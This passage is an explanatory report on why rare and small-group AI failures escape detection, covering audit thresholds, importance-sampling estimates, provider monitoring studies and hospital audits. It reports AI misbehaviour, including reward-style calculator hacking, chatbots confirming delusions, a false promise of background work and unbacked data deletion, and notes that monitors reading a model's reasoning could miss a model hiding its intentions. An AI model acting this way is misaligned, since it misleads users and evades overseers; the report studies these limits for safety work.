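They assumed that the audit would find any new type that occurred at least 10 times in the sample. They allowed for up to 10 unknown types, and accepted a 5 per cent chance that any type above the threshold would fall short of 10 occurrences. Dividing 5 per cent by 10 leaves 0.5 per cent for each type. If a type should occur λ times on average in a sample of this size, the actual number varies around λ by chance. The threshold is the λ at which nine or fewer occurrences have a probability of 0.5 per cent:

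e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ⁹/9!) = 0.005

The solution is λ = 20.0. Dividing by 700,000 gives 2.86 per 100,000, or 1 in 35,000. The rule of three gives a lower figure for the same sample, about 0.43 per 100,000, because it covers one type of behaviour and assumes a single occurrence is enough to reveal it.

In a billion replies, a behaviour just below the threshold would occur about 28,600 times.

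Perfect recall is the assumption that the audit never overlooks a type with 10 occurrences, and the evidence for it is thin. Williams and colleagues report that their audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release if the audit had existed then, but they call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. If the auditor needs to recognise 10 cases but recognises only a quarter of those that occur, the threshold rises to 11.4 per 100,000. Some of the graders also rely on the model's written reasoning, so they could miss a model that kept its intentions out of that reasoning.

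OpenAI also states that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, or 0.5 per 100,000. This limit probably comes from the sample size, because the forecasts for GPT-5.4 used about 200,000 earlier conversations, in which a behaviour of that frequency would turn up once on average. It applies to known behaviours for which a grader already exists, whereas the limit of 2.86 per 100,000 applies to unknown types and to the larger sample collected after release. With 200,000 conversations, the audit rule behind the 2.86 figure would give a threshold of 10 per 100,000, so before release the audit could not rule out a new fault as common as 1 in 10,000 replies.

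The rate of wrong doses in the earlier example is far below all of these limits. If one message in 1,000 asks about a dose, and one in 100,000 of the answers is wrong, a wrong dose occurs once in 100 million messages. A uniform sample of all conversations would almost certainly miss it.

### Making rare failures common

Williams and colleagues suggest that later versions of their method could oversample risky cases and then correct for the bias, a technique statisticians call importance sampling. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried it on very small models with one to four layers. They estimated how often a chosen word or symbol would be the model's most likely next one when the input was random text. Using about 4.3 billion random inputs, they found true rates ranging from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. They allowed each estimation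 method only 65,536 runs of the model.

Wu and Hilton's importance sampling searches for inputs that make the chosen output likely, then corrects the estimate for having searched. It beat a second approach, which extrapolates from the model's internal activity, and both beat ordinary random sampling. But if the search finds no input that triggers the output, the estimate is zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that this often happens with the rarest outputs.

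Their alternative splits a rare event into a series of more common steps. If one case in ten passes a first threshold on the way to the failure, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on, six steps give a rate of one in a million. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses the same decomposition. The method requires a score for how close each case came to failing, and many failures have no obvious score, since an answer either contains a slur or does not. In Parulekar and Liu's tests, also on very small models, the best method depended on how heavily each kind of error was penalized. When underestimates were penalized much more than overestimates, a method that tended to guess too high could do best.

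In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to the full answers of chat models. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B chose the most likely word at each step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 per cent drew at least one harmful answer.

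Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive. The researchers therefore made an unsafe version of each model by adding a "steering vector" to its internal activity, which pushes it towards harmful answers. They sampled from the unsafe version and weighted each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it:

estimated rate = average of h × p/q

Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, p is the answer's probability under the original model, and q is its probability under the unsafe version. The unsafe version produces each answer with frequency q, and multiplying q by p/q gives p. Adding up p over all harmful answers gives the original model's true rate of harm.

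Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer with probability 1 in 10,000, and the unsafe version gives it half the time. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, the answer appears about 250 times. Each appearance is weighted by the ratio of the two probabilities, 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the correct rate. Taking 500 samples from the original model instead would have had a 95 per cent chance of finding no cases.

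In Angell and colleagues' tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates. The comparison used 10,000 ordinary samples per request, so it cannot confirm estimates far below 1 in 10,000. The method also requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm.

Reweighting is unreliable when the unsafe version rarely produces some of the original model's harmful answers. Suppose the original model has two harmful answers, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000. The unsafe version gives the first half the time and the second only once in a million samples. A run of 500 samples will almost certainly miss the second answer, and its estimate will be half the true rate. About one run in 2,000 will include the second answer, with a weight of 50, which raises the estimate to about 10 per cent, 1,000 times the true rate. The average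 over many runs is correct, but nearly every run gives an estimate that is too low, and researchers can't tell from its results that an answer is missing.

Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, measured how often this sort of failure happens. They generated a billion short answers from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and counted simple features such as swear words, Chinese characters and mentions of goblins. This gave 21 test cases with known rates between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10. They checked how well altered versions of the model could recover those rates from 960 answers.

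The better low-compute methods, which choose or combine written instructions that encourage the behaviour, were off by a factor of roughly 20 to 90 on average. The most accurate method fine-tuned the model on genuine examples of the behaviour and was off by a factor of about four at its largest compute budget. It matched the accuracy of the low-compute methods only after about a million runs of the model. With that many runs, ordinary sampling would have found about ten cases of a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 runs, enough to estimate its rate to within a factor of about two. Altered models that covered the behaviour poorly mostly gave estimates that were too low.

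The steering vectors that Angell and colleagues used worked well for some behaviours and failed for others. In nine of the 21 test cases, including every one about goblins, steering could not make the behaviour appear in even 10 per cent of answers. Steering may work better for harmful requests because, as earlier research found, a single internal direction largely controls whether a model refuses.

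An accurate risk estimate for one request can be far off for a similar one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about 1 in a million to 19 per cent with the riskiest rewording. The researchers then used 30 per cent of the reworded requests to forecast the worst risk among the other 70 per cent, and the forecasts were close. But they split the requests at random, so rewordings of the same request could appear in both groups. Forecasting the risk of entirely new requests would be harder.

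### What outsiders can estimate from public chats

Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's logs, but they can replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues tested this approach with WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats. The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5-series models and compared the results with the rates observed after release.

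Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those from recent OpenAI conversations. With an error of 2.44, a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be forecast as 4 or 24. That is accurate enough to distinguish common faults from rare ones, but often not to tell which of two similar models is safer. The WildChat forecasts were right about which model had the lower rate of a given misbehaviour 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

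Outsiders usually cannot read a model's private reasoning. When the graders worked without it, the average error for misaligned behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The results may also overstate how well WildChat forecasts behaviour, because its users were talking to older versions of ChatGPT. Nobody has shown that it forecasts the behaviour of other companies' models equally well.

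Sample size limits outsiders too. GPT-5.4 produced extremist content at a rate of 4.6 per 100,000 replies, so a replay of 100,000 conversations would contain four or five cases. For unknown types of misbehaviour, the audit rule described above would give a threshold of 20 per 100,000. Replaying all of WildChat would lower the threshold to about 2 per 100,000, but outsiders would have to pay to generate and grade a million replies.

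A small deployer could use its own records instead. The clinic that drafts 4,000 medication instructions a year could have the model answer each request 1,000 times. If the wrong doses come from randomness in how the model generates text, about 40 would appear among the four million answers, whereas in normal use the clinic would wait decades to see two. A grader with 99.9 per cent specificity would also raise about 4,000 false alarms, which someone would have to check. If the fault depends on an unusual combination of medicines that none of the clinic's patients takes, repeating the requests will not reveal it.

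## What providers see in millions of conversations

After release, a provider can count what happens in real conversations instead of forecasting it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published such counts, some from samples of more than a million conversations. Even at that scale, the counts are sensitive to small measurement errors and leave out a lot of traffic.

### Users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The news site The Decoder applied this rate to roughly 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer estimate. With the 1.2 billion weekly users it has claimed since, the same rate would give 1.8 million, but the rate may have changed,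 and the user count may include some people twice.

This figure measures how many users are in distress, not how many ChatGPT has harmed. Many of these people would have been suicidal even if they had never used it, and some may have found help through it. Chat logs cannot show whether the chatbot makes things worse on balance, because they contain no data on similar people who don't use it.

OpenAI based the estimate on detailed guides to the signs of risk, which outside mental-health experts reviewed. It also reported that about 0.05 per cent of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Neither rate shows how many people are affected in a year, because that depends on how many people appear in more than one week.

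OpenAI warned that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the results considerably. It accepts some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. The post does not give the false-alarm rate, but even a tiny one would matter. Suppose a system checks messages one at a time and wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000. If a typical user sends 50 messages a week, the system would wrongly flag about 0.05 per cent of users each week, a third of the published figure. Missed cases would lower the figure.

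OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of replies that fell short of its guidelines on suicide and self-harm by 65 per cent. But it didn't publish the rate before the update, so outsiders cannot calculate how many poor replies remain. If each of the 1.2 million people received one relevant reply a week, a fall from 10 per cent to 3.5 would leave 42,000 poor replies a week, and a fall from 1 per cent to 0.35 would leave 4,200. OpenAI did publish a score of 91 per cent on more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, up from 77 per cent, but it cautioned that error rates on such tests do not represent ordinary traffic.

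### Finding faults through users' reactions

OpenAI could count suicidal users because it had decided to look for them. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how the company also searches for faults that nobody has thought of yet. Reasoning models review past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow this. They identify conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, assess whether something the chatbot did could have caused the change, and group their diagnoses by theme.

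In one conversation, a user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro to delete certain data. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows, without asking what the user meant or making a backup, and the user came back to complain that all the data was gone. In another, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours. A third user grew annoyed because the chatbot had ended eight replies in a row with the same offer of further help. One offer would have been harmless, so a grader that checked each reply separately could easily have missed the problem.

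Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. This makes them a good place to look for violations, but most violations may still be elsewhere. For example, if moods worsen in 5 per cent of conversations, a doubled rate means those conversations contain less than 10 per cent of all violations.

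Sheahan offers some evidence that the judges detect real differences. Without being told what to look for, they found GPT-5 less colloquial than GPT-4o and less prone to untrue statements. These findings matched user feedback and OpenAI's release notes. When tested against expert labels, newer judges found more of the real faults and raised fewer false alarms than older ones.

The method depends on the user reacting within the conversation, and many harms produce no reaction there. Someone who is told a wrong dose and believes it may thank the chatbot and leave. If the person with the Excel file had closed the window before running the macro, the answer would have looked successful in the log.

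People outside the conversation cannot react in it. In one case, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common request in romance scams. The judges noticed this case only because the pleas for money made the user sound distressed, and Sheahan calls the detection fortunate.

### Harmful answers that users like

Some harmful conversations please the user. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied what they call disempowerment, in which a chatbot leads people to hold false beliefs, adopt moral judgements that are not their own, or act against their values. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from none to severe.

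The researchers mostly rated the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows what someone later believes or does. A severe case of what they call reality distortion might be a chatbot confirming a user's delusion about a government plot. They found severe potential for reality distortion in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1,100 in the sample. They found severe potential for each of the other two kinds of disempowerment less often, but still in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations.

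In some conversations, users indicated that the harm had already happened. Some had adopted conspiracy theories and ended relationships because of them. Others had sent a message that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it. Counts of these cases are probably too low, since many people never return to the conversation to report what happened.

| What the provider counted | Rate | Share of |
|---|---|---|
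| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | ChatGPT users in a week |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | ChatGPT users in a week |
| Possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | ChatGPT users in a week |
| Severe vulnerability of the user | about 0.33% | Claude conversations |
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076% | Claude conversations |
| Signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% | Claude conversations |
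| Signs that the user had acted against their values | 0.018% | Claude conversations |

The ChatGPT and Claude rates are not comparable, because one person can have many conversations in a week. Claude's rate also varied by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Software conversations made up about 40 per cent of use. If more people used Claude for programming, the overall rate would fall even if conversations about relationships were no safer.

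Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to those in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief. A search for worsening moods would tend to miss these cases. However, the people who rate conversations may not be typical users. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, so a user may have liked some other part of it.

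Among the rated conversations, the share with at least moderate potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not determine why. New models may have contributed, but users may also have become more willing to describe personal problems, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings.

The precision of the rates can also mislead. The study gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.045 to 0.052 per cent for signs of adopted false beliefs. The interval accounts only for chance in sampling the 1.5 million conversations, not for mistakes by the model that rated them. In validation, more than 95 per cent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but by that measure, rating a moderate conversation as severe counts as a success. If 0.5 per cent of all conversations were moderate and the model rated a tenth of those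 as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a severe rate of 0.05 per cent. Sharma and colleagues say their results should not be taken as high-precision estimates.

They also analysed each conversation separately, so a crisis that built up over weeks, like those people described on Reddit, could appear as a series of unrelated conversations, none of them severe.

### How privacy protection hides small groups

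Much of the disempowerment study relied on Clio, an Anthropic tool for studying conversations without having staff read them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details. Clio then groups similar summaries into clusters and discards any cluster with too few conversations or separate accounts. A model writes a title and a description for each remaining cluster. A final check removes descriptions that contain private information, and most analysts see only the clusters and descriptions that remain.

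Clio's minimum cluster size can hide a fault that affects many people. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum. With that minimum and a sample of a million conversations, a problem must occur in at least 1 conversation in 20,000 for its cluster to be kept. A problem that occurs once in 50,000 would appear about 20 times in the sample, and Clio would discard the cluster. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, the same problem would occur about 2,000 times a day.

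A small group can also go unnoticed inside a larger cluster. To name a cluster, the model reads 50 randomly chosen summaries from it, along with 50 from outside it for contrast. Suppose Claude mistranslates Tigrinya in 1 per cent of the conversations in a cluster about translating official letters. There is a 61 per cent chance that none of these conversations is among the 50 sampled from the cluster. If one is, the model will probably still describe the cluster as about translating letters.

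There are good reasons to keep the minimum cluster size. Anthropic counts information as private if it could identify a small group, such as a business with 15 employees or a village of 100 people. A cluster of one small clinic's conversations could reveal its patients' illnesses, even without names. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found private information in about 10 per cent of the raw conversations and 1.5 per cent of the summaries, but in none of the cluster descriptions. The model that writes the summaries had instructions to leave such information out but sometimes failed, and a minimum size works without relying on a model to follow instructions. Removing the minimum could also make users trust Anthropic less, and people who fear exposure may stop discussing the problems that researchers want to study.

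The company could keep the minimum group size and still use a model to report the error rate for Tigrinya conversations without describing what anyone wrote, but someone would first have to suspect a problem there. Clio's main advantage is that it can reveal patterns nobody suspected, and the minimum size removes that advantage for small groups.

Anthropic lifts the minimum when it uses Clio for safety investigations. A small number of authorised staff can then see small clusters and trace them to individual accounts. Most of the cases the company has published from this work concern misuse by customers, such as a network of accounts producing spam for search engines. Staff could use the same access to look for faults that harm small groups, but the published cases do not show them doing so. Even without a minimum, Clio is poorly suited to finding a single extreme case, because it works by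 finding similar conversations. Anthropic also keeps the number of clusters secret, because knowing it could help abusers work out how small a coordinated campaign must be to avoid forming its own cluster.

### Traffic outside the samples

The clinic that drafts medication instructions would probably not appear in any of these studies. Williams and colleagues' simulation of model releases excluded employees' conversations and those from Codex (OpenAI's coding tool), ChatGPT Enterprise (its service for large organisations) and the API, through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products. Anthropic's published results also come from consumer conversations. The rates therefore describe consumer use of chatbots, and may be wrong for a bank's lending assistant or a hospital's scribe.

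Some consumer conversations are missing too. Williams and colleagues excluded Temporary Chats, which people may well prefer for subjects they want to keep private. They also excluded conversations with file attachments, because their software could not process them. This leaves out conversations in which someone uploads a blood test or a tenancy agreement and asks what it means, where a wrong answer could do serious damage.

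A provider may monitor traffic that it leaves out of its published research. For example, Anthropic runs Clio on part of its API traffic for safety investigations but exempts certain customers, including trusted organisations whose agreements forbid it to retain their data. When customers run a model on their own machines, the provider normally receives no data from it. If 500 hospitals ran the same faulty model this way, the evidence would be in 500 separate sets of logs, and the developer would learn of the fault only if a hospital reported it.

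### Faults that users noticed first

Even a provider with plenty of data can miss a common fault. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), three separate faults in Anthropic's systems made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 were affected, about 200 times the rate of severe reality distortion potential in the disempowerment study. Users complained, but at first the problem looked like normal variation in quality. According to Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), user reports helped identify the faults, and Anthropic had addressed all three by 12 September.

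In *Anthropic*, a blog post about the incident, Willison quotes the company's explanation for the delay. Anthropic's evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and can still finish a task. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback, which made the errors harder to find and reproduce.

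Another difficulty was that some people got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong type of server, the same user's later requests were likely to go there too.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Anthropic made three unrelated changes to Claude Code, its coding tool, in March and April 2026. Each affected a different share of traffic at different times, so users described very different symptoms. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the company traced the changes after investigating those complaints. The underlying model and the API had not changed, so a test that sent questions directly to the model would have found nothing wrong.

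Monitors miss problems at other companies as well. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Yan and colleagues, which found that people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents in generative AI cloud services. The share that monitors miss could be higher, because the analysis could not include incidents that nobody reported. The figure covers failures in running a service and may not apply to harms such as bad medical advice. Someone whose false belief a chatbot has just confirmed lacks the obvious reason to complain that a programmer has when their code stops working.

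## Why small deployments and small groups stay invisible

A hospital, bank or council that uses an AI system may notice a fault that the provider missed. Nobody can tell from real data how many faults these organisations overlook, because the true number is unknown. In a simulation, researchers add the harm themselves, so they can count how often a test finds it.

### Groups too small to test

A hypothetical council uses an AI system to screen grant applications. The system refuses 90 per cent of applicants, including all 34 from one ethnic minority. By the method of Ferrara and colleagues, this is not statistically significant evidence of discrimination. The group would need at least 35 applicants, all of them refused.

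The test for small groups initially treats every possible refusal rate as equally likely, then updates on the observed decisions. If the system has refused all n members of a group, the probability that the group's true refusal rate is 90 per cent or lower is about 0.9ⁿ⁺¹. For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level to show that the rate is above 90 per cent, this probability must fall below 2.5 per cent. It is 2.503 per cent after 34 refusals and 2.25 per cent after 35, so the test needs at least 35 refusals.

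Ferrara and colleagues call this boundary a resolution limit. It depends on the system's overall refusal rate. If the system refuses 30 per cent of all applicants, six refusals in a group of ten are statistically significant. If it refuses half of all applicants, it takes nine, so even eight refusals in the group would not be significant.

Some auditors flag any gap above a fixed size, such as 10 percentage points, without checking whether it could be due to chance. Ferrara and colleagues tried this on COMPAS, a set of records on US criminal defendants, using 20 random splits of the data. For one small group, the rule flagged unfair treatment in only about half of the splits.

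Groups above the limit can be hard to assess too. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes a simulation with a planted gap of 15 percentage points, as when a lender approves 85 per cent of sound borrowers in general but only 70 per cent of those in a small group. The researchers varied the group's size and recorded how often a standard test found the gap.

| People in the group who should be approved | Groups in which the test found the gap |
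|---|---|
| 5 | 9% |
| 10 | 23% |
| 30 | 52% |
| 80 | 85% |
| 120 | 95% |

The 9 per cent is hardly better than guessing, because the same test flagged 7 per cent of groups that had no gap in a companion simulation. The sizes in the table also leave out applicants who should have been refused. Those applicants made up half of each group in this simulation, so 120 sound borrowers meant about 240 applicants.

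The paper also uses German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. Dividing the applicants by combinations of protected characteristics gave 32 groups, averaging about 16 people each in the half of the data used for training. The researchers could certify almost none of the gaps between these groups. The lender may have treated them all fairly, but the data were too sparse to tell.

Adjusting the model to remove every apparent gap works poorly, because many of the gaps are noise. In the simulation, one such adjustment shrank the average gap in the smallest groups by 9.0 percentage points on the training data but by only 3.7 points on new data. The paper's own method concentrates on gaps with statistical support. This avoids some wasted effort but, according to the paper, can leave a real disparity in a small group uncorrected.

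### An audit of synthetic patients

In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested a full audit procedure on computer-generated patients. They created 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases, trained models to predict who was ill, and compared error rates across 15 characteristics, such as race, insurance and housing, and across three combinations of these characteristics. The results describe the audit procedure and are not evidence about any real hospital.

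The audit had 78 subgroups, with a median size of 308 patients. The smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30. Roy and colleagues state that detecting a gap of 5 percentage points with 80 per cent power takes roughly 8,000 patients per group, and no subgroup was close to that size.

Their table does not support the figure of 8,000 patients. It gives 73 per cent power to detect a 5-point gap with 8,000 patients and 88 per cent with 12,000, so 80 per cent power would require nearly 10,000. The table also lists 1.6 points as the smallest detectable gap with 8,000 patients, but a test that misses a 5-point gap more than a quarter of the time cannot reliably detect a smaller one. These errors hardly affect the conclusion, because the median subgroup is at least 25 times too small whether the requirement is 8,000 or nearly 10,000.

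The required number is so large partly because only ill patients can be missed cases, as with the scan tool. Distinguishing a detection rate of 30 per cent from one of 35 per cent takes about 1,370 ill patients per group, by the sample-size formula given earlier. If only 17 per cent of patients are ill, the lowest share in the benchmark, each group needs about 8,100 patients in total.

The shortage of ill patients also affected which gaps were statistically significant. Error rates differed by an average of 27 points between racial groups, and by 18.5 points between patients with and without secure access to food. Although the racial gap was larger, it was significant in only 11 of the 16 diseases, while the food-security gap was significant in all 16. The smallest racial group had about nine ill patients, compared with 123 in the smaller of the two food-security groups.

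For age, the average gap was 11 points and was never statistically significant. But the smallest age group had about 30 ill patients, too few to reliably detect a gap below 33 points. Roy and colleagues point out that an audit can find no significant disparity because none exists, because it examined the wrong features, or because the group was too small, and that the reported result looks the same in each case. They recommend publishing the number of relevant cases and the minimum detectable effect beside every gap.

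### Which hospitals check their AI

Hospitals can find a predictive model's faults in their own data only if they test for them. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of US hospitals and found that 61 per cent of those using predictive models had tested them for accuracy on local data, and only 44 per cent had tested them for bias. Testing was more common at hospitals with high operating margins, at members of hospital systems and at those that had built their own models.

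The following year's survey showed more testing. ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, reported in 2025 that 82 per cent of hospitals using predictive AI had evaluated at least a few of their models for accuracy and 74 per cent for bias, while 79 per cent had monitored or evaluated some after adoption. Most of the rest answered "don't know", and only about 3 to 5 per cent appear to have skipped a given check entirely. Rates differed widely by type of hospital, though ONC's breakdown appears to count only hospitals that checked all or most of their models.

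| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | Checked accuracy | Checked bias | Monitored after adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |

Belonging to a health system makes a much bigger difference than size. This suggests that access to shared staff and expertise matters more than the number of beds, although system members may differ in other ways, such as wealth. The survey question also covered evaluations that used data from the hospital "or health system", so a small hospital could answer yes because its parent organisation had tested a model on patients elsewhere.

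About half of the invited hospitals answered the survey, and they described their own practices. ONC weighted the answers to represent hospitals nationally, but weighting cannot fully correct for hospitals that skipped the survey because they had little to report.

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same 2024 survey to count how many of the three checks each hospital performed on most or all of its predictive models. Forty-seven per cent of hospitals performed all three, and 33 per cent performed none. Of those that performed none, 28 per cent were already using generative AI.

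*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77 per cent of US hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than twice the share of a year earlier. The most common use was writing up consultations, at 73 per cent. Critical access hospitals, which are small and remote, were less likely than others to use predictive AI but about equally likely to use generative AI, once the researchers had allowed for other differences. An AI scribe that gets medication schedules wrong could therefore be in use at many hospitals that have few patients and no one assigned to check it.

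Even a hospital that performs every check may have too few cases to find a modest fault. Suppose a vendor says its tool flags 80 per cent of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A small hospital tests the tool on 20 past sepsis cases and will reject it if it flags 12 or fewer. The hospital would have a 98 per cent chance of rejecting a tool that flags just 40 per cent of cases, and a 3 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting one that meets the vendor's claim. But if an update cut the rate from 80 to 70 per cent, the hospital would need about 290 sepsis cases from before the update and 290 from after it to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing the drop.

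Systems with large faults do get into use, so the 20-case check is worth doing. Roy and colleagues cite an outside evaluation of a sepsis model that many US hospitals use. It found that the model performed substantially worse than its developer had reported and missed a large share of cases at the recommended alarm setting.

### Why staff miss or misattribute AI faults

*AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) describes why hospitals' existing safety reporting can miss faults in AI tools. Patients and their families often notice harm early, but they seldom know that an AI tool played a part in their care, so their complaints may not mention it. Clinicians may not know either, because a tool can be built into software they already use, and they may not notice when an update changes how it behaves.

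Suppose an AI scribe leaves a blood thinner out of a discharge summary and the patient later has a stroke. The family complains about the doctor who signed the summary. The hospital records a documentation error and reminds doctors to check their notes. When the scribe makes the same mistake for another doctor a year later, nobody connects the two events.

Joyce and colleagues also warn that hospitals may miss errors that a tool makes consistently. They consider near misses, such as a wrong dose that a nurse catches in time, especially useful because they are often more common than harm. Their paper draws on a workshop and on discussions with health systems, developers and regulators. It offers plausible explanations for missed reports but does not measure how many are missed.

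Better training and reporting would help with the scribe, but they cannot make up for a lack of cases. Detecting the scan tool's rise in missed cancers requires 31,200 cancer cases with the tool and another 31,200 without it. A hospital that diagnoses 300 cancers a year would need more than a century to collect either group.

A hospital network that diagnoses 40,000 cancers a year has enough cases but may have nobody to analyse them. Hiring analysts would solve that part of the network's problem. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and relevant US regulations, and named unequal capacity to govern AI as one of four main gaps in the oversight of hospital AI.

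The network's analysts would also need patients' later diagnoses to find out which scans the tool got wrong. More staff could collect these diagnoses, but only if other hospitals shared them.

The network also needs a comparison group. If all its hospitals switched to the tool at once, the analysts could compare the results only with earlier years. Introducing the tool first at a randomly chosen half of the hospitals would give them a fairer comparison. A single small clinic could alternate between weeks with and without the tool, but it would still have too few cancers to detect a difference.

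The same obstacles can arise outside medicine. A lender sees whether the people it approved repay their loans, but it never learns whether those it refused would have repaid. A school can check an AI grader against its teachers' marks, but may have only three pupils who write in a particular dialect. Surveys of hospitals cannot show how often schools, lenders or councils carry out such checks.

### Whether small deployments matter less

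A provider with limited staff might reasonably concentrate on its largest customers, because a fault that would harm few people at a clinic with 2,000 uses a year can harm thousands in a national service.

But small deployments add up, as the 5,000 clinics in the dosing example did. If 10,000 deployers each use the same model 2,000 times a year, their 20 million uses produce about 200 wrong doses. A single service of that size could find all 200 in its own records. Among the small deployers, about 9,800 would have no wrong doses, 196 would have one, and two would have two.

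Small effects are especially hard to see in small deployments. If a complication normally follows 1 use in 1,000 and a tool raises that rate by 10 per cent, a deployer that uses the tool 2,000 times a year can expect 2.2 complications a year instead of 2.0. No such deployer could notice the difference from its own records, though someone who combined the records of many deployers might.

This reply holds only if the deployers share the fault, which is plausible when they buy the same product. In ONC's survey, 80 per cent of hospitals that used predictive AI got at least some of it from the company that supplies their patient-record software. Finding a fault in one clinic's settings protects only that clinic's patients, so it makes sense to spend less on looking for it than for a fault that affects a national service. But different local faults in thousands of clinics could still add up to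 a lot of harm.

Some measures of fairness also give less weight to small groups. Ferrara and colleagues discuss one by Kearns and colleagues that multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population. On the hospital phone line described earlier, one caller in 2,000 speaks Tigrinya, and 25 per cent of these callers' calls fail, compared with 3 per cent of other calls. That gap of 22 percentage points scores 0.011. A one-point gap affecting half of all callers would score 0.5, about 45 times as much.

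That ranking is sensible if the aim is to prevent as many failed calls as possible, but it is a poor guide to how the hospital treats any one caller. A Tigrinya speaker has a one-in-four chance of not getting through, no matter how few others speak the language. Providers that fix only the faults with the highest totals will also tend to leave the same small groups with unfixed faults.

### Whether small sites notice more

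People in small organisations often know the individuals they serve. A nurse in a village clinic may remember that a patient takes warfarin and see at once that the AI's summary has left it out. An analyst reading logs at a large provider doesn't know the patient. The hospital surveys cover formal evaluation, so they would not record this kind of checking.

Detection at a small site works best for errors that someone can recognise in a single case and that happen fairly often. It depends on how many members of the affected group the site serves. A clinic whose patients are mostly Eritrean would soon learn that its phone line cannot understand Tigrinya, even with only 20 calls a day, and it may handle more Tigrinya calls than a hospital ten times its size.

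Close attention helps much less when the harm is rare. Suppose staff at the clinic in the dosing example notice 90 per cent of wrong doses, while the large chat service notices only 10 per cent. The service has 3,000 wrong doses a year, so it still finds 300 of them. The clinic gives one wrong dose every 25 years on average, so its staff notice one about every 28 years.

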